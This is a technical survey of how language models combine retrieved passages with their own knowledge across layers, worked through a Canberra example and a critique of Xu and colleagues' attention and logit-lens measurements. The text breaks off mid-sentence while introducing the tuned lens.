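# Where a language model combines retrieved text with its own knowledge: layer-by-layer studies of retrieval-augmented generation

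## How a language model processes a prompt that contains retrieved text

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step finds passages related to a question and places them in a language model's prompt. The model then writes its answer as a continuation of the passages and the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched an index of 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia and passed what it found to BART, a text-generating network with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search-engine queries, the system produced the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best model in their comparison that used no search had 11 billion parameters and scored 36.6%.

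A model with a passage in its prompt has two sources of information for its next word. The *retrieved text*, or context, consists of the passages that the search step added. *Internal knowledge* is whatever the model can state from its trained weights alone. Papers usually call this "parametric knowledge" because the weights are the model's parameters. Lewis and colleagues found that reliance on the two sources can change within a sentence. When their system wrote a quiz clue that mentioned the novel *The Sun Also Rises*, it depended heavily on one passage for the word "Sun" and on no passage in particular for the rest of the title. Given "The Sun", BART completed the title without any search. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, the system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time.

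*Fusion* is the combining of retrieved text and the model's own knowledge in one next-token prediction. When the two sources agree, the output doesn't show which one supplied the answer, so experimenters often make them disagree. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to insert a false answer, such as "Milan", into the passage. If the model then answers "Milan", it took the answer from the passage. This test shows which source the model used, but finding where in the network the model chose between them requires following a prompt through the layers.

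### One prompt, seventeen tokens

Most of the layer-by-layer studies examine decoders, networks that process text from left to right and predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used about the simplest arrangement, joining the top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph to the question. Suppose the passage is "Canberra is the capital of Australia.", the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the model has so far written "The capital is". If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the passage fills positions 1 to 7, the question 8 to 14 and the partial answer 15 to 17, and the model must now predict token 18. The passage supports "Canberra", but a small model working from its weights alone might well favour "Sydney".

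In *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) write $R$ for the retrieved text and $x_{1:i-1}$ for the *prefix*, which is everything else before the token $x_i$. The model's prediction is $p(x_i \mid R, x_{1:i-1})$ with the retrieved text and $p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$ without it. The prefix includes the question as well as the words already generated, so in the example it runs from position 8 to position 17.

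The model starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-2-7B, the model in Xu and colleagues' main experiment. The vector at one position after a given layer is the *hidden state* of that position. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a *feed-forward block* (also MLP or FFN), which transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that was already there:

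$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the hidden state after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of the attention block, and $m^{l}$ is the output of the feed-forward block. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. After the last layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks. No block overwrites earlier contributions, but a later block can cancel one by adding its opposite.

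To make a prediction, the model normalises the final hidden state at position 17 (rescales its numbers to a standard range) and multiplies it by the *output matrix*. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

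An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. In each head, position 17 produces a query vector, and every position it may attend to produces a key vector and a value vector. The match between the query and each key gives a score, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that attention is the only component that takes in information from other positions, so position 17 can get information from the passage in positions 1 to 7 only through attention. Feed-forward blocks can then rework that information or add information from the model's learned weights.

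### Which tokens can read the passage

Each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The network enforces this with a *causal mask*, which sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity so that its weight is zero. During training, this prevents the model from predicting a word by copying it from the text ahead.

When the passage comes first, information from "Canberra" can reach the prediction by two routes. Position 17 can attend to position 1 directly, or the word "Australia" in the question, at position 13, can take in information from position 1 in an early layer and pass it to position 17 in a later one. If the question comes before the passage, the second route disappears because a token cannot attend to later tokens. The passage tokens can then attend to the question, and the last position can attend to everything, but the question's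 hidden states are the same whatever the passage contains.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) measured how much such a change of order lowers accuracy on multiple-choice reading tests. They tested 21 decoders, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four test sets. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and answer options, and 54.54% when it came after them, which is close to what the models scored with no passage. The last position could attend to every word of the passage in both cases, but when the passage came last, the models had processed the question and option tokens without it.

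One might suspect that the models simply had less practice with the second arrangement. Ok and Lee checked this by comparing nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which have seen more prompts in the passage-first style, and found nearly identical gaps. Five worked examples in the passage-last order raised accuracy by only 3.1%. Networks without a causal mask over the prompt were a more telling comparison. Encoder-only models such as BERT, in which every token can attend to every other, showed a gap of 0.02 points, and Flan-T5, which has an encoder of that kind followed by a decoder, showed 2.30. (BART has the same two-part design, so the original system of Lewis and colleagues would not have had this problem to the same degree.)

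Ok and Lee also intervened on the decoders, using two methods common in this literature. *Attention blocking* prevents chosen positions from attending to chosen tokens. When they blocked the option tokens from attending to the passage in passage-first prompts, accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%. *Patching* replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another run. In passage-last prompts, they replaced the option tokens' hidden states in the middle-to-late half of the layers with those from a passage-first run on the same item, and accuracy rose from 54.54% to 60.49%. Repeating the options after the passage, without patching, raised accuracy to 62.76%.

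These results support the causal-mask explanation, but the sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. Blocking pushed accuracy well below 54.54%, the level the models reach when the options come first and also cannot attend to the passage. Some of the 26.8-point drop therefore probably comes from running the network in a condition it never met in training, and not only from the lost information. Patching recovered about 6 of the 14.7 missing points. Most retrieval studies ask open questions, with no options in the prompt, so the size of the order effect may not carry over to them. The causal mask still limits which tokens can attend to which in those studies, so the prompt order partly determines which routes researchers can find.

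### Measuring attention to the passage

The *attention share* is the fraction of a position's attention weight in a layer that falls on a given set of tokens. Take one head at position 17, with these weights:

| Tokens | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" (position 1) | 0.30 |
| rest of the passage (2 to 7) | 0.15 |
| question (8 to 14) | 0.25 |
| partial answer (15 to 17) | 0.30 |

The head puts 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45 of its weight on the retrieved passage and 0.55 on the prefix. If the layer had one other head, which put 0.05 of its weight on the passage, the layer's average would be 0.25. A head that spread its weight evenly over all 17 tokens would put 7/17, or about 0.41, on the passage, because the passage contains 7 of them.

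When a prompt contains only the passage and the prefix, their shares sum to one, so the prefix's share rises whenever the passage's share falls. Weight on the question counts toward the prefix even where the question's hidden states already carry information from the passage, so the measure misses passage information that arrives through the question. Calculating the passage's share at every layer gives a curve. Its *peak layer* is the layer where this share is greatest, excluding the early layers, where the curve can have a separate bump. Xu and colleagues found that the curve falls after this peak, in the last layers of the network, and much of the later argument is about what that fall means.

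### Reading a hidden state as a prediction

Attention weights record where information may have come from. To see what a hidden state would predict, researchers use the *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in August 2020 in the post *interpreting GPT*. The model normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it earlier:

$$p^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h^{l})\big)$$

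$W_U$ is the output matrix and Norm is the model's final normalisation. At the last layer, $p^{l}$ is the model's actual prediction. At any earlier layer, the experimenter calculates it, and the model neither computes nor uses it. It can still be informative because every layer adds to the same vector, called the residual stream, so the directions that represent particular words at the end often have a similar meaning a few layers earlier. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) provides a toolkit that applies the same formula to newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

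The original post applied the lens to a 48-layer version of GPT-2. Early layers mostly gave nonsense, or words of the right grammatical type. A reasonable guess tended to appear somewhere in the middle, and the remaining layers refined it. In one example, which resembles retrieval, the text uses the word "plasma" and later repeats the phrase that led up to it. GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" again, but the lens shows the word only in the very last layers. Nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model retrieves the word late, but also warned that the lens reveals only part of what a hidden state contains. The word could have arrived earlier, in a form that the output matrix does not translate into "plasma". In some models the lens reveals little until late layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a case in GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens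 yields nothing interpretable before layer 21, while a variant with a trained translation for each layer gives readable results earlier.

Comparing two such readings calls for a distance between probability distributions, and the usual choice is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD). For distributions $P$ and $Q$, let $M$ be their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

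Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Canberra" and "Sydney", and the lens gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after one layer, then 0.9 and 0.1 after the next. With $P = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.6, 0.4)$, the average is $M = (0.75, 0.25)$. The first sum is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.75) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.25) \approx 0.072$, and the second is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.75) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.25) \approx 0.054$. Adding half of each gives a JSD of about 0.063 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The JSD is the same if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, and it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, about 0.693, for distributions with no word in common.

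The JSD between successive layers of one run measures how much a layer changes the word prediction, and it may be large even when the prompt contains no passage. To measure how far the passage has moved the prediction by a given layer, one can compute the JSD at that layer between a run with the passage and a run without it.

Some studies skip the translation into words and compare the vectors themselves by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

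$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. If a hidden state is (3, 4) and a layer adds (1, −1), the new state is (4, 3), and the cosine similarity between old and new is 24/25, or 0.96. Two states with a high cosine similarity can still lead to different predictions, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a small change in direction can be enough to make "Canberra" a more likely prediction than "Sydney".

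### What would count as an answer

These studies examine in which layers the retrieved passage influences the prediction. This involves three events, which may happen in different layers. Information about "Canberra" has to move from position 1 to position 17, perhaps by way of the question. It has to take a form that the output matrix can turn into a word, and it has to outweigh whatever the model's weights contribute in favour of "Sydney". Attention shares give evidence about the movement and the logit lens about the form, but neither on its own establishes that a given layer was needed for the answer.

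To test whether an internal state causes an output, the experimenter has to change something inside the network. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish patching, which can test causes, from observational tools such as the logit lens, which find correlations between internal states and outputs. They score a patch by how much of the lost probability it restores. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.80 with the true passage and 0.10 with a corrupted one. If copying one layer's activation from the first run into the second raises the probability to 0.66, the patch has recovered (0.66 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 80%, of the lost probability.

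Attention blocking can similarly test where reading happens. If position 17 cannot attend to the passage in layers 25 to 32 and the model still answers "Canberra", it did not need to read the passage directly in those layers. If the same block in layers 15 to 24 brings back "Sydney", position 17 was reading necessary information from the passage there. Locating fusion is harder because it involves both sources. An experiment would also have to find where the support for "Sydney" comes in and show that the two contributions meet in the layers in question.

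## The measurement that found attention leaving the retrieved text in the last layers

Shicheng Xu, Liang Pang, Huawei Shen and Xueqi Cheng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences claimed that a model reads its retrieved passages in the middle layers and merges them with its own knowledge in the last ones. They first released their paper as *Unveil the Duality of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), then revised and retitled it for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. They wanted to predict, one token at a time, whether retrieval would help or harm the output, so they needed to estimate which words the passages support. They planned to take this estimate from the model's attention at the layer where the merging begins, so they first had to find that layer.

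They ran two experiments to find it, mainly on LLaMA-2-7B with questions from Natural Questions. The first tracked attention to the passages, and the second tracked the word prediction.

### Experiment 1: attention to the passages

For each layer, Xu and colleagues add up the attention from the current token to all the tokens of the retrieved text. In the Canberra example, this is the total weight that position 17 puts on positions 1 to 7. The sum climbs steeply to a first peak in layers 0 to 5, dips, climbs again to its maximum near layer 23, and falls from layer 24 to layer 32.

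Xu and colleagues attribute the three parts of the curve to three stages of processing. In the first few layers, the model processes word forms and grammar across the whole input, so it attends to all of it, including the passages. In the middle layers, it selects the content relevant to the next token, finishing at the curve's maximum. In the last layers, it uses that content, and "the attention shifts from R to prefix".

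### Experiment 2: changes in the word prediction

Experiment 2 runs the model twice on the same prefix, once with the retrieved text and once without it. In each run, Xu and colleagues apply the logit lens after every layer and compute the JSD between each layer's distribution and the previous layer's. They then subtract one run's JSD from the other's and drop the sign:

$$D^{l} = \Big|\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(\tilde p^{\,l-1}, \tilde p^{\,l}\big) - \mathrm{JSD}\big(p^{\,l-1}, p^{\,l}\big)\Big|$$

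Here $\tilde p^{\,l}$ is the lens distribution after layer $l$ with the retrieved text, and $p^{\,l}$ is the one without it.

Suppose that in the run with the passage, one layer moves "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.9 and "Sydney" from 0.4 to 0.1. The JSD is about 0.063. In the run without the passage, the same layer moves "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.2 and "Sydney" from 0.7 to 0.8, for a JSD of about 0.007. $D^l$ is then about 0.06. It would be the same if the run without the passage had made the larger change. It would be zero if both predictions had shifted by equal amounts towards different cities.

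In LLaMA-2-7B, $D^l$ stays very small up to layer 23 and rises sharply from layer 24 to layer 32. Xu and colleagues take a change in the word distribution as the sign of fusion, so they conclude that fusion happens in these last layers.

Subtracting the run without retrieval accounts for the changes that late layers make to predictions even when the prompt contains no passage. In *DoLa*, which Xu and colleagues cite for their use of the lens, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) asked LLaMA-7B who the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize was, and in which year. They measured the distance between the lens distribution at every second layer and the final one. This distance stayed very high into the upper layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", but was very small from the middle layers on for function words and words that the model copied from the question.

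That second pattern affects the interpretation of $D^l$. If the model treats words copied from a passage as it treats words copied from a question, the run with the passage may settle on its answer early, while the run without it is still changing in the last layers. $D^l$ would then rise late because of the run without retrieved text. The published curve cannot rule this out because the formula discards the sign, but separate curves for the two runs would show which one causes the late rise.

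### The three stages

Put together, the two curves give the three-stage account that later papers cite.

| Layers | Attention to the passages | $D^l$ | Inferred stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | sharp rise to a first peak | very small | lexical and syntactic processing |
| 5–23 | dip, then rise to the maximum | very small | text matching |
| 24–32 | fall | sharp rise | distribution fusion |

*Text matching* means extracting information relevant to the next token from the passages. *Distribution fusion*, which the first version of the paper called "knowledge fusion", means combining that information with what the model's weights contribute.

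Some of the stages are better supported than others. For the first, Xu and colleagues rely on earlier research that found word-level and grammatical information in the early layers of language models. Neither of their own experiments tests for this, and an early peak in attention could have other explanations. The rise in attention supports the second stage, and both curves support the third. All three stage names are interpretations of what the model might be doing, based on the shape of the curves. Xu and colleagues changed nothing inside the network, so they could not check whether the model needs layers 5 to 23 for reading or layers 24 to 32 for combining.

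### The same curves in OPT and Mistral

An appendix repeats both experiments with two other models, OPT-6.7B from Meta and Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI, on three other question sets: TriviaQA (trivia questions), WebQuestions (questions that people typed into a search engine) and SQuAD (questions that annotators wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs). It gives values at every fourth layer. These are three of the six combinations:

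| Layer | OPT, TriviaQA: attention | OPT, TriviaQA: $D^l$ | Mistral, TriviaQA: attention | Mistral, TriviaQA: $D^l$ | Mistral, SQuAD: attention | Mistral, SQuAD: $D^l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
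| 20 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 28 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The attention curve has a similar shape in all six combinations, with a first peak at layer 4, a low point at layer 12 or 16, and its maximum at layer 24. Values are available only for every fourth layer, so the true maximum could lie a few layers to either side, which is consistent with layer 23 in LLaMA-2-7B. By layer 32, the value has dropped to about half of the maximum in every case, for example from 0.86 to 0.43 for OPT on TriviaQA.

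A fall of about half is large, but the model still attends to the passages. At layer 28, the OPT value on TriviaQA is 0.69, which is higher than at layer 16, where the model is supposedly in the middle of selecting relevant text. The numbers therefore show where attention to the passages is greatest, but not that the selection is complete at that point.

The curves for $D^l$ fit the account less well than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call the appendix results consistent with the main run. They describe $D^l$ in LLaMA-2-7B as very small until layer 23. In Mistral on SQuAD, it has already risen from 0.13 to 0.57 by layer 24, which is 62% of its total rise, and attention to the passages was increasing for most of that stretch. Across the six combinations, between 32% and 62% of the rise in $D^l$ comes at or before the layer where attention peaks. On these numbers, the difference between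 the two runs grows while attention to the passages is still increasing and continues to grow after attention starts to fall, so two overlapping processes would describe the results better than two successive stages.

The evidence is also limited to three models, each with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. The appendix gives one number per cell, with no measure of spread and no count of the tokens behind it. Xu and colleagues did not evaluate their method on models with 33 or 65 billion parameters, citing computing costs.

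### The rule for the layer where fusion starts

To use these findings in a working method, Xu and colleagues turn them into a rule that picks a layer. Let $f(l)$ be the attention to the passages in layer $l$, let $g(l)$ be $D^l$, and let $a$ be a small threshold. Fusion starts at

$$l^{*} = \Big\lfloor \tfrac12\Big(\arg\max_{l} f(l) + \min\{\,l : g(l) > a\,\}\Big) \Big\rfloor$$

The first term is the layer where attention to the passages is greatest, and the second is the first layer where $D^l$ exceeds the threshold. The rule averages the two and rounds down. With the LLaMA-2-7B curves, attention peaks at layer 23 and $D^l$ begins to rise at layer 24, so the average is 23.5 and $l^*$ is 23.

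Averaging the two layers works well when they are close together, but when they are far apart it gives a layer where neither event happened. This could occur for individual tokens, because the first term takes the highest point of the whole curve, which can be the early peak. In the appendix, the early peak is only 0.07 to 0.17 lower than the later one. If a token's peak at layer 4 were the higher one and $D^l$ crossed the threshold at layer 24, the rule would choose layer 14, near the low point of the attention curve.

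Xu and colleagues tested the rule. They had LLaMA-2-7B generate tokens with and without retrieval, and used attention at layer $l^*$ to judge whether retrieval had helped or harmed each one. They then replaced the rule with a fixed layer, trying each one from 0 to 32. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Fixed layers in the middle of the network scored higher than early or late ones, and the rule beat every fixed layer.

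This is decent evidence that attention in the middle-to-late layers is the best indicator of how well the passages match the next word, which supports the "text matching" part of the account. It doesn't show that fusion begins at $l^*$, because the layer where relevance is easiest to measure may not be where the model combines the passages with its own knowledge.

### A threshold that doesn't fit the tables

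The paper suggests setting the threshold $a$ to $5 \times 10^{-7}$. The smallest value of $D^l$ in the appendix is 0.08, which is 160,000 times larger. With this threshold, every combination in the appendix would cross at layer 0, and the rule would give (24 + 0)/2 = 12 for OPT on TriviaQA, the layer where attention to the passages is lowest after the early peak. So the threshold and the tables can't be in the same units.

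The second problem with the tables is that all six values at layer 32 lie between 0.79 and 0.89, while the difference between two JSDs in nats cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. The values would be possible if Xu and colleagues used logarithms to base 2, which would make the maximum 1. But a typical $D^l$ of 0.82 would still require the final layer to replace nearly the whole prediction in one run and barely change it in the other, which is hard to believe.

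*DoLa* offers a possible explanation. Chuang and colleagues multiplied the JSD by $10^5$ in their figure, so their raw values must have been tiny. The JSD is a sum over all the tokens in the vocabulary, but the version of their method in Hugging Face's software library takes the mean, which can produce values this small. (The code also swaps the two distributions inside each term, which removes the $\ln 2$ ceiling.) LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a mean of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ corresponds to a sum of 0.016, which is a sensible size for a threshold.

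If Xu and colleagues computed their JSD in this way, they must have multiplied the results by some constant before putting them in the tables. A factor of $10^5$, as in *DoLa*, is too small, because it scales the threshold to 0.05, and every value in the tables is still above that. A factor of $10^6$ scales it to 0.5. Among the layers listed, $D^l$ then first exceeds the threshold at layer 28 in five of the six combinations and at layer 24 in the sixth, which is roughly where the rule requires it to.

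This is a guess. If it is right, the 0.82 at layer 32 for Mistral on TriviaQA represents a difference of only about 0.026 nats. The rise would still be sharp, but it would start near zero and end at a very small value. Xu and colleagues state in their conference abstract that their code is in the supplementary material, so readers can settle the units from the code rather than the tables.

The layer numbers raise a smaller doubt. A network with 32 layers has 32 attention blocks, but the tables give attention values for both a layer 0 and a layer 32, numbering that implies 33 layers. In *DoLa*, layer 0 is the word embedding, the vector that a token has before any layer has processed it. If the tables follow that convention, layer 0 has no attention block, and there is no earlier layer for $D^0$ to compare it with.

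If the tables contain the true values times a constant, the peak layers and the percentages of the rise given above are still correct, but the absolute sizes are not. Until the units are known, nobody can use these values to determine how much retrieval changes a prediction in the last layers, or to compare $D^l$ with divergences from other papers. The attention values may have a similar problem. They all lie between 0 and 1, so they could be plain attention shares averaged over heads, in which case OPT's passages receive 86% of the weight at layer 24. But the description of Experiment 1 refers only to a sum of attention scores and doesn't specify how the heads are combined.

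### Less attention on the passages, more on the prefix?

Xu and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the retrieved text but did not report how much goes to the prefix. The claim that attention shifts from the passages to the prefix is an inference from the drop in attention to the retrieved text.

A fall in attention to the passages would imply an equal rise in attention to the prefix only if the prompt contained nothing else. A LLaMA-2 prompt normally begins with a start-of-text marker, and many prompts also contain an instruction such as "Answer the question using the passages". Language models often put a good deal of attention on the first token, whatever it is. Suppose one layer puts 0.60 of its weight on the passages, 0.30 on the prefix and 0.10 on the start marker, and a later layer puts 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45. Attention to the passages has halved, and attention to the prefix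 has also fallen. The published curve would look the same as if the prefix had gained everything the passages lost.

This would be easy to check, because the computation that produces the attention weights on the passages also produces the weights on the prefix and the start marker. Plotting a curve for each would show where the attention went. The result matters because the fusion explanation depends on the prefix. If the last position attends to the question and the partial answer in the late layers, it may be fitting the selected content into the sentence. If it attends to the start marker, the simpler reading is that most heads have stopped collecting information from anywhere, and that the late change in the prediction comes from the feed-forward blocks or from what the hidden state already contains.

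### Later measurements in other models

Several later studies have plotted attention to relevant text across the layers, but they used other models or measures, so they don't replicate this measurement. *LFD* (2025) comes closest in model and data, with tests that include Llama-2-7B and Natural Questions, but it uses different layer-by-layer scores.

*Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) used attention to rank search results by relevance, on two standard collections of search queries from 2019 and 2020. In all the models it tested, ranking quality rose to a peak near the middle layers and then fell. The best single layer ranked results better than all layers combined.

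*Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026) studied an embedding model, a network that turns texts into vectors for search, using 400 questions that require facts from more than one document. For each layer, it took the eight heads that focused most on the linking clue and measured how often they led to the correct next document. The success rate fell over layers 0 to 3, stayed low until layer 12, rose to its peak at layer 23 and dropped in the last layer, 35. The curve is similar to that of LLaMA-2-7B, with the peak about two thirds of the way through the layers. Between layers 24 and 34, however, the rate fluctuated, whereas attention declined steadily in the experiments of Xu and colleagues.

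Both studies measure whether attention picks out the correct text, rather than how much attention the passages receive in total. A layer can give the passages little attention and still direct most of it to the correct sentence. The two results therefore add support for the view that matching happens in the middle-to-late layers, but they provide little evidence about the fall in attention that follows.

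Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured both quantities. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, to read a collection of documents in its prompt and write the four-digit code of the one that answers a query. As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output at layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01, because the irrelevant documents together took up a growing share of the weight. At every collection size tested up to 10,000 documents, individual attention heads ranked the right document first more often than the model wrote its code, although they too became less reliable. Attention can therefore rank the right text first while putting very little weight on it, and the model can still fail to produce the answer.

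## What attention shares and intermediate predictions can and cannot show

In the late layers, attention to the passages falls and $D^l$ rises. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the last layers combine the passages with the model's own knowledge, but at least two other explanations also predict the fall in attention.

In the Canberra example, suppose position 17 gives the passage much less attention in layer 30 than in layer 23. If the model is *combining* its sources, it has finished picking out "Canberra" and is now weighing it against "Sydney", the city its trained weights favour. If internal knowledge is *taking over*, the late feed-forward blocks are adding support for "Sydney" and the passage is losing influence. If the model has *already copied* what it needs, the hidden state at position 17 contains "Canberra" by layer 23, and reading the passage again would add nothing.

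The accounts overlap, since a model could copy the city first and combine it with internal knowledge afterwards. But the difference matters to anyone building a retrieval system, because takeover would be a fault worth correcting, while a model that has already copied the answer is working as it should.

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) reports an observation that fits two interpretations. In the later layers, the hidden states for prompts with relevant documents moved closer to those for prompts with no documents. The paper infers both a benefit (the later layers integrate the evidence with internal knowledge) and a drawback (internal knowledge increasingly dominates and weakens the evidence).

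### Attention sinks

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to assign attention even when no token is useful to it. Many heads assign it to the first token of the prompt. Xiao and colleagues (2023) named such tokens *attention sinks* in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In Llama-2-7B, they found heavy attention to the first token in nearly every layer after the first two. When they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the model predicted text almost as well as before, so the position of these tokens seems to matter more than their meaning.

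In retrieval prompts, the attention on the first token (the sink) can depend on which documents the prompt contains. *AttnComp* (2025) measured this in 16 heads in the 14th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first token received about the same attention whether the documents were the top 20 search results or those ranked 41 to 60, but substantially more when they were random.

The late fall in attention to the passages could have a similar cause. Once there is nothing more to collect from the passages, the heads' attention may return to the first token rather than move to the prefix. This would fit both a model that has already copied the answer and takeover.

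Sinks also make some of the numbers that Xu and colleagues report look odd. For OPT on TriviaQA, attention to the passages reaches 0.86. If that is a share of the total attention, only 0.14 remains for the first token, the question and the partial answer, which is very little if OPT has a sink as strong as Llama-2's. The passages may have come first in the prompt and the count may have included the first token, in which case the curve partly measures attention to the sink.

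### Attention weight is not contribution

An attention head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so each vector's length matters as much as its weight. If the vectors in each group point the same way, a share of 0.8 on vectors of length 1 and a share of 0.4 on vectors of length 2 both contribute a vector of length 0.8. Attention to the retrieved passage could therefore halve between two layers while the passage contributes just as much.

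Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring this product in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*. For position $i$ attending to position $j$, they compute

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output transformation. Earlier research on BERT had found that many heads attend mostly to separator tokens, which carry no content. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors of these tokens are very short, so the heads get little from them despite the high weights. In a translation model, their measure also matched words with their translations more accurately than the attention weights did.

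*FACTUM* (2026), a method for detecting false citations in retrieval-augmented answers, makes a related distinction between which tokens a head attends to and what information it takes from them. Unlike the curve of Xu and colleagues, it also scores the attention weight on the first token separately.

A contribution's length doesn't show its direction, so two contributions of length 0.8 cancel if they point in opposite directions, and a long one may do nothing to favour "Canberra" over "Sydney". Projecting each contribution onto the difference between the two cities' rows in the output matrix measures its direct effect on the scores, but not what later layers do with it.

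An older dispute concerns whether attention weights explain a prediction at all. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer and found that the weights correlated only weakly with other measures of which words mattered. For many inputs, they could also construct a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) found that removing the most heavily weighted items often did not change the decision, while ranking items by gradients usually identified a smaller set whose removal did.

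In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights separately for each input while holding the rest of the network fixed. A trained network may be unable to produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones on some of the datasets, so these datasets could not show whether attention explains anything. A simpler network performed better when given the learned weights as a fixed guide than when given weights they had trained to mislead, so the learned weights did carry useful information.

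I think the reply is right about the adjusted weights, but it doesn't help much with the late layers of a decoder. The networks in that dispute had one attention layer just before the output. In LLaMA-2-7B, 32 attention blocks add to the same hidden state, and each feed-forward block can change what attention added.

### Opposite predictions with a $D^l$ of zero

Because $D^l$ ignores the direction of a change, it can miss the effect of a passage completely. Suppose both runs reach a layer with "Canberra" and "Sydney" at (0.5, 0.5). In the run with the passage, the layer moves the prediction to (0.9, 0.1), and in the run without it, to (0.1, 0.9). Each step has a JSD of about 0.102 nats, so

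$$D^l = |0.102 - 0.102| = 0$$

The two runs now predict different cities, entirely because of the passage. The JSD between the two new predictions is about 0.368 nats, more than half the maximum.

The measure can also rise when the two runs converge. If the run with the passage is already at (0.9, 0.1) and stays there, while the other run moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), $D^l$ is 0.102 even though the layer has removed the difference between them. So the passage may already have had an effect in the middle layers when $D^l$ is low there, and its effect may not be growing in the last layers when $D^l$ is high. Computing the JSD between the two runs at each layer would avoid both problems, although it would still depend on the lens.

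### Why the logit lens can miss early information

A hidden state can contain a word in a form that the output matrix doesn't convert into a score for that word. In a simplified model, hidden states have only two numbers, and the output matrix represents "Canberra" as (0, 1) and "Sydney" as (0, −1). If layer 10 stores "Canberra" as (1, 0), both cities score 0, and the logit lens gives each a probability of 0.5. If layer 24 then turns the state into (0, 1), the scores become 1 and −1, and the probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.88. The lens shows a large change at layer 24 even though the information has been present since layer 10.

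*Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applied the lens to questions with several documents in the prompt. The right answer usually first became the top prediction in the middle or later layers. When the relevant document was in the middle of a long prompt, the model needed many more layers to settle on that answer, so an answer the lens reads from an intermediate layer may not be the final one.

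The *tuned lens* corrects for such changes of direction with a trained matrix $A_l$ and a constant vector $b_l$ for each layer:

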